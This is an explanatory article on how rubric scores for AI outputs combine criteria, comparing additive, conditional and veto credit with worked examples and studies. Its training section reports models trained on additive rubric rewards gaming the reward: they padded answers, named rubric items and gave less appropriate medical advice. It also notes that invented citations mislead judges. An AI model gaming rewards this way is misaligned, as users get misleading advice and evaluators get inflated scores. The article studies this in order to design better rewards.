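# Conditional and additive credit in rubric-based scoring of AI outputs

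## What are additive and conditional credit?

Rubric-based scoring grades an AI system's output against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and combines the verdicts into one number. Each criterion usually has a weight, the number of points it is worth, and a judge decides whether the output meets it. The judge can be a person or a program, but in recent work it is mostly another language model.

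Additive and conditional credit are two rules for combining the results on individual criteria into a score. Under additive credit, each criterion earns its points independently, and the score is their sum. Under conditional credit, some criteria earn points only if the output also meets a more important one. The two rules give the same score to an output that meets the important criteria, but conditional credit gives a lower score to one that fails them and does well on the criteria that depend on them.

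Suppose a purchasing manager asks a model which of two suppliers charged less last year, and by how much. A rubric might give 3 points for naming the right supplier, 3 for the right price difference, and 1 each for staying under a hundred words, putting the answer in the first sentence, showing both totals in a table and avoiding jargon. The supplier and the price difference are core criteria, because an answer that gets either one wrong hasn't done what the manager asked. The other four are secondary criteria, which improve an answer that already meets the core ones.

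*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based scoring, takes its definition of a rubric from educational measurement. It also borrows that field's distinction between analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, and holistic rubrics, which yield a single overall grade. The choice between additive and conditional credit is explicit only in analytic rubrics, because a judge giving a holistic grade combines the criteria without showing how. Criteria can also be graded or categorical, but yes/no criteria are enough to show how additive and conditional credit differ.

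The resulting score has two uses, both of which Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. It can rank models, as in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. It can also train them: in reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, which training pushes the model to increase. An inaccurate score does more harm in training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a judging error adds noise when the set of responses is fixed, whereas a systematic error in training becomes an incentive. This somewhat understates the problem in evaluation, where a systematic error can also put models in the wrong order, but the model adapts to the error only in training.

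### Three ways to combine the same verdicts

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) distinguishes two choices in designing a rubric score. The criteria determine what the judge checks, and the aggregation determines how the verdicts are combined into a number. The three rules below use the same criteria, weights and verdicts and differ only in aggregation.

Write $s_i$ for the verdict on criterion $i$ (1 if the output meets it, 0 if not) and $w_i$ for its weight. Additive credit is then the normalised weighted sum:

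$$R_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weight. Some rubrics also contain negative weights for things an output should avoid. The usual practice then is to divide by the sum of the positive weights alone and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.

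According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), some form of sum or average is still the default way to combine rubric scores. The paper also cautions that when a judge returns graded scores, two criteria with equal weights can move the total by different amounts, because the gap between the scores for meeting and missing a criterion can be wider for one than for the other.

Conditional credit splits the criteria into a core set $C$ and a secondary set $S$. The gate $g$ is 1 if the output meets every core criterion and 0 otherwise.

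$$R_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i s_i \; + \; g \sum_{i \in S} w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The gate affects only the secondary points and leaves the core points unchanged. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. In their scoring rule, a prerequisite criterion contributes to the reward through its own weight, and its link to a dependent criterion scales only what the dependent criterion earns. Their example is credit for using evidence, which they think should shrink when the underlying facts are wrong.

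A veto moves the gate outside the whole sum:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = g \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Now a single failed core criterion reduces the whole score to zero, even if the output met other core criteria. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) computes its training reward this way, multiplying the average rubric score by the product of the 0/1 verdicts on a special set of criteria. The benchmark *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking workflows, also sets the score to zero if any mandatory criterion fails. Part of its code does this by subtracting 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and then raising any negative result to zero. Because the weighted fraction can never exceed 1, a penalty that large works as a veto even without an explicit gate in the code.

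Back to the purchasing manager. One answer names the right supplier, gets the price difference wrong and meets all four secondary criteria. Addition gives it 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 points out of 10, or 0.7. Conditional credit closes the gate because one core criterion failed, so the 4 secondary points vanish and the 3 core points stay, for 0.3. The veto gives it 0. Three other possible answers help to show what each rule is doing:

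| Answer | Additive | Conditional | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both core criteria, no secondary ones | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One core criterion, every secondary one | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| One core criterion, no secondary ones | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No core criterion, every secondary one | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under addition, the tidy answer with the wrong figure beats the untidy answer that is right on both counts. This is compensation, where points from other criteria make up for a failed one. Conditional credit stops secondary points from compensating for a core failure, though core criteria still add up among themselves. If the supplier were worth 5 points and the price difference 1, an answer that got only the supplier right would still get 0.5. A veto prevents that too, but it gives this answer the same score as one that found nothing. That is a problem if the manager only has to choose a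 supplier, since the half-right answer helps with that, but not if the manager is about to negotiate on the price difference.

With a single yes/no core criterion, the two gated rules, conditional credit and the veto, give the same score. If the output meets the criterion, both rules award all the points it has earned. If it fails, both award zero, because there are no other core points for conditional credit to preserve. Here $g$ equals the core verdict $s$, so the veto's extra multiplication of the core points by $g$ changes nothing, because $s \cdot s = s$ when $s$ is 0 or 1. A mathematics problem with one checkable final answer is the standard case. The rules can give different scores when there are several core criteria or when a core criterion can earn partial credit.

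Published descriptions do not always make clear which rule is in use, so readers need to check which part of the score the gate multiplies. Yu and colleagues divide their criteria into essential and additional ones and say that additional criteria should refine the score only after the output has satisfied the essential ones, which sounds like conditional credit. However, their formula multiplies the entire weighted sum by a 0/1 mask. The mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more earn only partial credit. An output that fully satisfies one essential criterion and fails another therefore scores 0, so the rule is a veto in the sense used here.

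The score also depends on which core criteria an answer must meet to earn the secondary points. The version above requires both. If the rubric required only the supplier criterion, the answer with the wrong price difference would again score 0.7, even though the rule would still be conditional.

All of these gates are hard, meaning they are either open or shut. A soft gate reduces the dependent credit in proportion to the doubt about whether the core criterion is met. Suppose the judge is certain that the supplier is right but puts the probability that the price difference is right at 0.4. One simple soft gate counts that criterion at 0.4 of its 3 points and awards 0.4 of the 4 secondary points, so the answer scores (3 + 1.2 + 1.6) / 10 = 0.58. Lv and colleagues add a retention factor, which sets how much dependent credit remains when the core criterion definitely fails. Their formula becomes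 plain addition when the factor is 1 and a hard gate when it is 0 and verdicts are yes/no, so a rubric can fall anywhere between additive and conditional credit. At 0.2, their default for a strong prerequisite, an answer that certainly has the wrong price difference would keep a fifth of its 4 secondary points and score 0.38.

### Dependent marks in examinations

British mathematics examiners use both kinds of credit, often within one question. Under Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance*, a candidate earns method (M) marks for knowing a method and attempting to apply it. Accuracy (A) marks are conditional credit, because examiners may award them only if the candidate has earned the relevant M marks. B marks are additive, because they reward accuracy independent of method. Method marks can also be conditional. Pearson Edexcel (2024) explains that "dM" denotes a method mark that depends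 on something else, which the notes to the mark scheme identify.

A differentiation question in the *A-level Mathematics Paper 2 Mark scheme* (2023) from AQA, another exam board, has one mark of each type. The curve is $y = \frac{x^2}{8} + 4\sqrt{x}$. Rewriting $\sqrt{x}$ as $x^{1/2}$ earns the B mark, differentiating at least one term correctly earns the M mark, and a fully correct derivative earns the A mark. A candidate who rewrites the root but differentiates both terms wrongly earns the B mark but not the other two.

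A worked answer in AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) shows the effect of a gate. The first step of the problem is 25 × 2 ÷ 4 = 12.5, and the second is to take three fifths of the result. The mark for the second step depends on earning the mark for the first. One student forgets to divide by 4, gets 50, and correctly takes three fifths of it to reach 30. The scheme allows the second step to start from the student's own figure, but the student gets no mark for it because they missed the first mark. Under additive marking, they would have earned the mark for the second step.

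In these mark schemes, accuracy marks depend on the method being right, whereas rubrics for AI outputs typically give credit for style or brevity only if the answer is correct. The mark schemes therefore show that conditional credit is workable, but not which criteria should be core. Examiners also accept indirect evidence of the method. AQA gives full marks for a correct final answer with no working, unless the question demands working, because the answer implies the method. Pearson Edexcel is stricter on longer questions, where examiners need to see enough working to identify the method.

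### From a score to a training signal

When a rubric score serves as a reward, the size of the score often matters less than how it compares with other scores for the same prompt. Group-relative training, whose best-known form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several outputs for one prompt, scores each of them, and rates each against the rest. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, with eight outputs to a group, the rating or "advantage" of output $i$ is

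$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If every output in the group has the same reward, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and, as *DAPO* (2025) spells out, so is the update from that prompt. Variants of GRPO handle the division differently, but they cannot get a lesson out of a uniform group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two of them: Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO removes the groups that have no spread. Leaving out the division does not help with identical rewards, *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes, because the difference from the mean is already zero.

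The four answers in the table can serve as a small group. Under addition, their mean score is 0.5, and the largest advantage, about 1.26, goes to the tidy answer with the wrong price difference, while the fully correct answer gets 0.63. Under conditional credit, the fully correct answer gets an advantage of 1.41, the two half-right answers get 0, and the answer that meets no core criterion gets −1.41. Under the veto, the fully correct answer gets 1.73 and the other three each get −0.58. Without the fully correct answer in the group, conditional credit still separates the half-right answers from the one that meets no core criterion, but the veto scores all three at zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

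## How can a wrong answer score well when points are added?

Most rubric scores are sums, for good reasons. A sum is easy to check, because anyone can list the criteria an output met and add up their weights. Nobody has to decide which criteria are core, which is hard when an output has to be accurate, complete and safe. A judge's mistake also has a limited effect on the score. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct price difference in the purchasing manager's question, the answer loses 3 points under addition. Under conditional credit it can lose 7, because it also loses the 4 secondary points.

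Rao and Callison-Burch add that scoring criteria one at a time makes the judge less likely to confuse one quality with another and lets designers measure the judge's reliability on each. Conditional credit keeps both advantages because a gate acts only after the judge has judged each criterion. A flat weighted sum ignores dependencies between criteria, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, so it can give credit that the output hasn't earned.

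### Addition in practice

The best argument for adding points is that it rewards partial progress. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which an AI agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric. The judge passes or fails every leaf, each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the final one. Some leaves cover whether the code for a step looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching results would be enough to define a replication, but they also give points for code and execution so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. An agent that writes most of the code and fails at the last step therefore scores higher than one that writes nothing. Some benchmarks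 give no partial credit. PhysicianBench, one of the medical benchmarks used in *InclusionMed* (2026), counts a case as passed only if the output passes every checkpoint.

Even PaperBench makes some credit conditional. A submission without the script that reruns its experiments gets zero on every execution and result leaf, however good its code looks. Some evidence suggests that code points alone only loosely predict replication. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code leaves, and for OpenAI's o1 model, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with those from the full benchmark.

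Gunjal and colleagues compared adding up credit for each criterion with letting the judge combine the criteria itself. For each question in medicine or science, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately and the reward was a weighted sum, with respective weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on either reward improved it. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues concede that fixed weighted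 sums "can be brittle", but value them because they are easier to control and interpret.

In their ablations, the choice of weights seems to matter little. On a held-out part of HealthBench, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, one trained without the category labels scored 38.8%, and one trained on the essential criteria alone scored 34.9%. Including the less important criteria raised the score, but HealthBench is itself a sum over many criteria, so a model that learns to meet more of them will score higher even if its core answers stay the same. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, because a multiple-choice test gives no points for presentation.

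In one of their sample rubrics, an answer can recommend the wrong dose and still score well. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. Of the rubric's 22 positive points, 5 are for the formula, 5 for the recommended dose and 12 for explanation and detail. An answer that meets every other criterion but recommends 400 milliequivalents keeps 17 points and scores 0.77. (With the category weights they used in training, it would score 0.81.) An answer that met only the formula and dose criteria would score 0.45.

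### How heavy must the core be?

In the simplest case, a rubric has 10 points and a single core criterion carries 5 of them. A wrong answer that earns every secondary point then scores 0.5, the same as a right answer that earns none.

This happens in HealthBench too, where each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points and an answer's score is its total divided by the positive points available. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through several examples from a medical assistant their own company develops. In one, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and losing oxygen. The assistant suggests a drug regimen and breathing techniques but no emergency referral. It misses 5 points for the referral, earns 5 for staying relevant and not asking for unnecessary context, and scores 0.5. An answer that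 made the referral early and clearly but asked for unnecessary context would have scored the same.

It is easy to work out when addition does keep right answers ahead on a single task. Let $W_C$ be the total weight of the core criteria, $W_S$ the total weight of the secondary ones, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest core weight. The lowest score for an output that meets every core criterion is $W_C$, before dividing by the total. The highest score for an output that fails one is $W_C - w_{\min} + W_S$, which it gets by failing the cheapest core criterion and meeting everything else. The first is larger exactly when

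$$w_{\min} > W_S$$

The smallest core weight must exceed the sum of all the secondary weights. The purchasing manager's rubric fails this test because each core criterion is worth 3 points and the secondary ones add up to 4. Raising both core weights to 5 would fix it. A plain correct answer would then get 10 points out of 14, and the tidy answer with the wrong price difference would get 9.

The condition becomes more demanding as the number of core criteria grows. If there are $k$ of them, each heavier than all the secondary criteria together, the secondary criteria must carry less than $1/(k+1)$ of the total points. With three core criteria that limit is a quarter, so four equally weighted secondary criteria would each get less than about 6% of the points. Criteria that small have little effect on the score, which defeats the purpose of including them. With conditional credit, the designer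 can make the secondary points as large as they like without putting an output that fails a core criterion ahead of a correct one.

Long rubrics usually fall far short of the condition. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, has 129 criteria. The heaviest, the accuracy of the final calculation, carries 10.36% of the weight when all the criteria apply. A workbook that failed only that criterion would keep almost 90% of the points. In practice a wrong final figure would often come with other failures, and many of the other criteria also concern substance, but failing any one criterion in a rubric this long can't lower the score much.

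Experts also don't reliably give the most important criteria the most weight. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to carry more points.

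Giving every criterion equal weight is a common way to avoid deciding how much each should count, and it makes the problem worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria all give credit for the same recommendation, and the less informative answer wins. Such overlap is easy to miss when checking a rubric against the weight condition, since three 2-point criteria that measure the same quality count as one 6-point criterion.

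Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and to derive the weights from its answers. If the comparisons are consistent, the criterion rated more important in a pair gets $\alpha$ times the other's weight, where $\alpha$ is fixed. Yang and colleagues report that this ranks answers better than equal weights do. But an answer that meets only the secondary criteria can still outscore one that meets only the core criterion. With one core criterion and $n$ equally important secondary ones, the core criterion outweighs the others combined only if $\alpha$ is larger than $n$, so a ratio that works for a short rubric can fail for a long one.

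Negative points are a more direct remedy. In another HealthBench example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a haemophilia patient is still bleeding after treatment and their blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It also takes off 10 if the answer never directs the user to emergency help. Without the penalty, an answer with the fluids and the dose but no call for help would score 15/25, or 0.6, while an answer that only said to call for help would score 0.4. With the penalty, the first answer scores 5/25, or 0.2, and correctly ranks below the second. The call for help now makes a difference of 20 points, more than the 15 available from the other two criteria together.

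Two other works build the same idea into their scoring. The reweighting prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a model set the penalty for a serious violation to at least the number of points the answer could gain from the criteria that the penalty guards, which is close to the weight condition. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) fixes the total weight of the answer-critical content regardless of how many minor checks there are, and gives a negative value to a statement that contradicts the required content, so an answer that omits a fact scores higher than one that gets it wrong.

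A penalty's effect depends on at what stage the scorer cuts off negative results, and accounts of HealthBench differ on this. The assistant's actual answer to the haemophilia question mentioned fluids but not the dose or the call for help, so it scored −3 points, or −0.12. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues raises such a score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, allows a single conversation to score below zero, and *InclusionMed* likewise limits only the final mean on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. A model that scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another averages 0.2 if the negative score stands and 0.4 if it is raised to zero.

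### Why a heavier core doesn't protect averages

A rubric can rank every pair of answers correctly on each task and still rank the models wrongly, because benchmarks compare models by their average score over many tasks. Suppose the core is worth 6 points out of 10, which satisfies the weight condition. A model that is always wrong but always polished averages 0.40. A model that is right on 60% of tasks but never polished averages 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second model beats the first by 0.6 to 0.4 on every task it gets right, but it scores 0 on the other 40% of tasks, where the first model still scores 0.4.

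With one core criterion, the average under addition is

$$\text{mean score} = c\,p + (1-c)\,q$$

where $c$ is the core's share of the points, $p$ is the share of tasks the model gets right, and $q$ is the average share of the secondary points it earns. When $c$ is 0.6, every point of accuracy trades against 1.5 points of polish, so a model can make up for being 10 percentage points less accurate by earning 15 percentage points more of the secondary credit. To be certain that a lead of $\delta$ in accuracy always wins, whatever the difference in polish, the core's share has to exceed $1/(1+\delta)$. That comes to 91% for a lead of 10 percentage points and 99% for a lead of one.

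The formula also leaves out something a user would care about, which is whether the polish falls on the right answers or the wrong ones. The last two models in this table have the same accuracy and earn the same number of secondary points in total:

| Model | Additive average | Conditional average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always wrong, always polished | 0.40 | 0 |
| Right on 60% of tasks, never polished | 0.36 | 0.36 |
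| Right on half, polished only when right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right on half, polished only when wrong | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Conditional credit doesn't rank models strictly by accuracy either. The third model is right less often than the second but scores higher because its correct answers are better presented. Whether that is desirable depends on the use, but at least all of the third model's points come from tasks it got right.

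### Stated weights and effective weights

So far the judge has made no mistakes. When it does, a criterion's influence on the score depends on both its stated weight and the gap between the judge's average score for outputs that actually meet the criterion and its average for those that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this gap the criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, so a criterion $k$ with stated weight $w_k$ has an effective weight of $w_k \Delta_k$. For yes/no verdicts, the gain is the rate at which the judge passes outputs that meet the criterion minus the rate at which it passes those that don't. For example, a judge that accepts 85% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones has a gain of 0.6.

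In the rubric with 6 core points and 4 secondary ones, the judge's gain on the secondary criteria might be 0.95, because it is easy to check whether an answer has a heading or stays under a hundred words. If its gain on correctness is 0.6, the core has an effective weight of 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and the secondary criteria 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. The wrong polished answer then scores higher on average than the correct unpolished one, even though the rubric's nominal weights meet the weight condition.

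These gains are made up, but uneven gains do occur in practice. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave yes/no verdicts on a dataset with known answers, its mean gain was 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37 (variance 0.136). A designer can't see such differences in the rubric and needs a set of outputs with known verdicts to measure them.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that all the gains were equal, but this mostly made the rankings worse. Rescaling Mistral-7B's raw scores reduced the share of answer groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling divides by the gain, so it magnifies random errors on any criterion where the judge barely separates good outputs from bad. Limiting how far any one score could move the total worked better.

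Replacing equal weights with the dataset's official importance weights also had mixed results. The share of correctly ordered groups fell in four of ten settings, rose in four and stayed the same in two. This is weaker evidence against weighting than it looks, because the experiment defined the right order by the number of criteria each answer met, counting each equally. It was therefore unlikely to show any benefit from weights that put correctness above style.

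### When style changes the verdict on correctness

The arithmetic also depends on presentation affecting only the presentation points. If good presentation makes the judge more likely to accept a wrong answer as correct, the answer can also receive core points.

Model judges respond to presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown headings and lists. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the five chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.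 Language-model judges from 2026 were less biased overall. But in these tests both answers were correct or had the same content, so the results show that judges prefer certain styles, not that they miss errors.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of right and wrong answers, embellished only the wrong one in each pair, and asked three judges to pick the better answer. Formatting did little harm. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, did so 91.2% of the time. Invented citations did much more harm, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing correctly 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

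No test used plain versions of both answers, so the judges might have got some of these questions wrong anyway. That can't explain all the errors, because adding a warning about appeals to authority to the prompt, with the same questions and answers, raised accuracy to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.8% for Gemma 4 26B. Text that looks like evidence can therefore seriously distort current judges' verdicts on correctness, while headings and bullet points have little effect.

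A rubric can reduce the problem if each quality is judged separately. When one judge scores several qualities at once, its overall impression influences each score, which educational researchers call the halo effect. In a preregistered study of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that using a separate model call for each quality halved the effect. Rao and Callison-Burch also judge criteria separately, and tested this on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations that include factually wrong but naturally written answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of the conversations. The implicit scoring that did best for Gunjal and colleagues lacks this protection, since the judge forms one impression of the whole answer.

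Separate calls don't help when the persuasive material is part of the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, either alone or with an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 29.7% with a plain, plausible one. Arguments written to persuade misled them no more than plain ones. The explanations made the judges readier to accept answers in general, without making them noticeably worse at telling right from wrong. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%). Because overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, a designer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the change.

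The comparison between a wrong polished answer and a right plain one can be redone using these results from real judges. On average, the judges accepted 70.3% of wrong answers with a plain explanation and 76.7% of right answers without one. If correctness is worth 6 points out of 10, the wrong answer gets an average of 4.2 of them and the right one 4.6. Any rubric that gives at least half a point for explaining the answer would put the wrong one ahead.

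The questions were hard and the judges had no reference answer. A rubric criterion often states the right answer, which should make judges harder to persuade. Explanations also made two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, reject more wrong answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best of the 14 at separating right answers from wrong ones, still accepted 32.3% of wrong answers with a plain explanation, compared with 90.5% of right answers without one. At those rates, a wrong answer would earn 1.9 core points on average and a right answer 5.4, so the 4 secondary points would be enough to overturn the right answer's 3.5-point lead.

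## What happens when a model is trained on added points?

Training shifts a model toward answers that score higher, so if secondary points are easier to earn than core ones, the model is likely to learn to earn the secondary points first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, measured the result in medical advice. Models trained on added points met more of the criteria in HealthBench's rubrics but did much worse on a second set of criteria about whether the advice suited the person asking.

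### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The study used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training questions came from RubricHub, a public dataset in which a medical question typically has a rubric of about 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, Doubao-mini judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the weighted sum of these yes/no verdicts was the reward for group-relative training. Each method had three runs of 300 steps with different random seeds.

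A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained models on rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which training never used. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

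Training on added points raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's HealthBench score rose from 31.4 to 36.4, while its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In repeated 4B runs, with the model saved every 50 steps, most of the drop came early. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

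The trained 4B model's answers were also almost four times as long, at about 11,700 characters instead of 3,000. Its reply to a user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

On HealthBench's set of physician-labelled verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 balanced F1). It did worse on the criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another developer, also scored the trained model far below the untrained one, at 14.4 against 33.7. Both judges then compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Among the pairs where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro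 preferred the untrained model in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

A judge from the same family as the training judge gave much more favorable results, with a gain of 17.7 points in coverage and a loss of only 8.2 points in appropriateness. A team that evaluates its model with such a judge could therefore see most of the benefit and little of the harm.

### Equal points for unequal effort

The study first considers how much reward a model gains by improving on a single criterion. If $p_i$ is the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward under addition is the usual weighted sum with $p_i$ in place of the verdict $s_i$. Raising $p_i` therefore always increases the expected reward at the rate $w_i / \sum_i w_i$, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer gets wrong. Recognising an emergency and reminding the user to drink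 water add the same reward if they have the same weight, even though a small model can already write the reminder and may not have the clinical reasoning to recognise the emergency. This argument concerns only the reward and doesn't prove that training will lead a model to the easy points, but it gives a prediction that the study could test without training anything.

The test rescored the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases with the training reward, after edits that resemble what trained models do. Naming a concrete item from the rubric without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and adding an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower it. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so only naming an item had an effect well above the noise.

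The 0.9-point drop is small even for an additive score. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one more criterion lowers the score by 3.3 points, so most deletions probably didn't change any verdict. The answer may have already failed the relevant criterion, or the judge may have found enough of the advice elsewhere in the text. Either way, the model got little reward for keeping the recommendation.

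Adding correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. The longer answers can therefore be less appropriate even without empty phrases, because the added true statements can make the decision harder to find.

### Criteria that count only together

The study's remedy, ProRubric, changes the rubric before training starts. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. The judge gives each paragraph one yes/no verdict, and a yes earns the combined weight of all the criteria in the group. The answer has to meet every one of them to get a yes. With $I_k$ for the criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde{w}_k$ for their combined weight, the reward is

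$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

For a criterion with a negative weight, $s_i$ becomes 1 when the answer avoids the behaviour it describes, and the weight counts as positive. If the chances of meeting the different criteria are independent, which is a simplification, the gain from improving on criterion $i$ in group $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\tilde{w}_k}{\sum_l \tilde{w}_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

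The product on the right is the probability that the answer meets everything else in the group. For example, a rubric might have 12 equally weighted criteria in three groups of four. Under addition, making an answer 10 percentage points more likely to meet one criterion adds about 0.8 points out of 100 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 0.4 points if the other three criteria in the group each have a 50% chance of being met, 2.4 points if they each have a 90% chance, and nothing if the model never meets one of them. Grouping therefore shifts reward away from isolated easy points and toward completing groups that are nearly complete.

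Each paragraph also ends with a failure clause, which describes something that makes an answer fail the whole group regardless of what else it contains. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the rubric's 32 criteria, which have a total weight of 233, into groups for recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected examinations and scans (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the group on possible causes if it gives a definite diagnosis or mentions only harmless explanations.

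Inside a ProRubric group, every criterion controls the points for all the others, whereas under conditional credit only the core criteria control other points. In the car accident rubric, an answer that sends the user straight to hospital but leaves out advice about not eating or drinking fails the emergency group and loses all 59 points. Under conditional credit with urgent evaluation as the core criterion, the same answer would lose only the points for the missing advice.

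ProRubric still adds the groups' points together. An answer to the car accident question that fails the emergency group can score as much as 174/233, or 0.75, by passing the other three. ProRubric therefore lets answers compensate only between whole groups, but passing the others can still offset failing the most important one.

Repeating the editing test with the grouped rewards gave mixed results. With the original criteria grouped word for word, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3 points). Under the full ProRubric reward, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, and adding a needless test now lowered it by 5.8. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points. The derivative suggests this is because, once an answer fails a group, failing another criterion in that group doesn't lower the reward further.

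### Which changes helped

The study trained the 4B model on several other versions of the reward to find out what made the difference. Each figure below is an average over three runs, except the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
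| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
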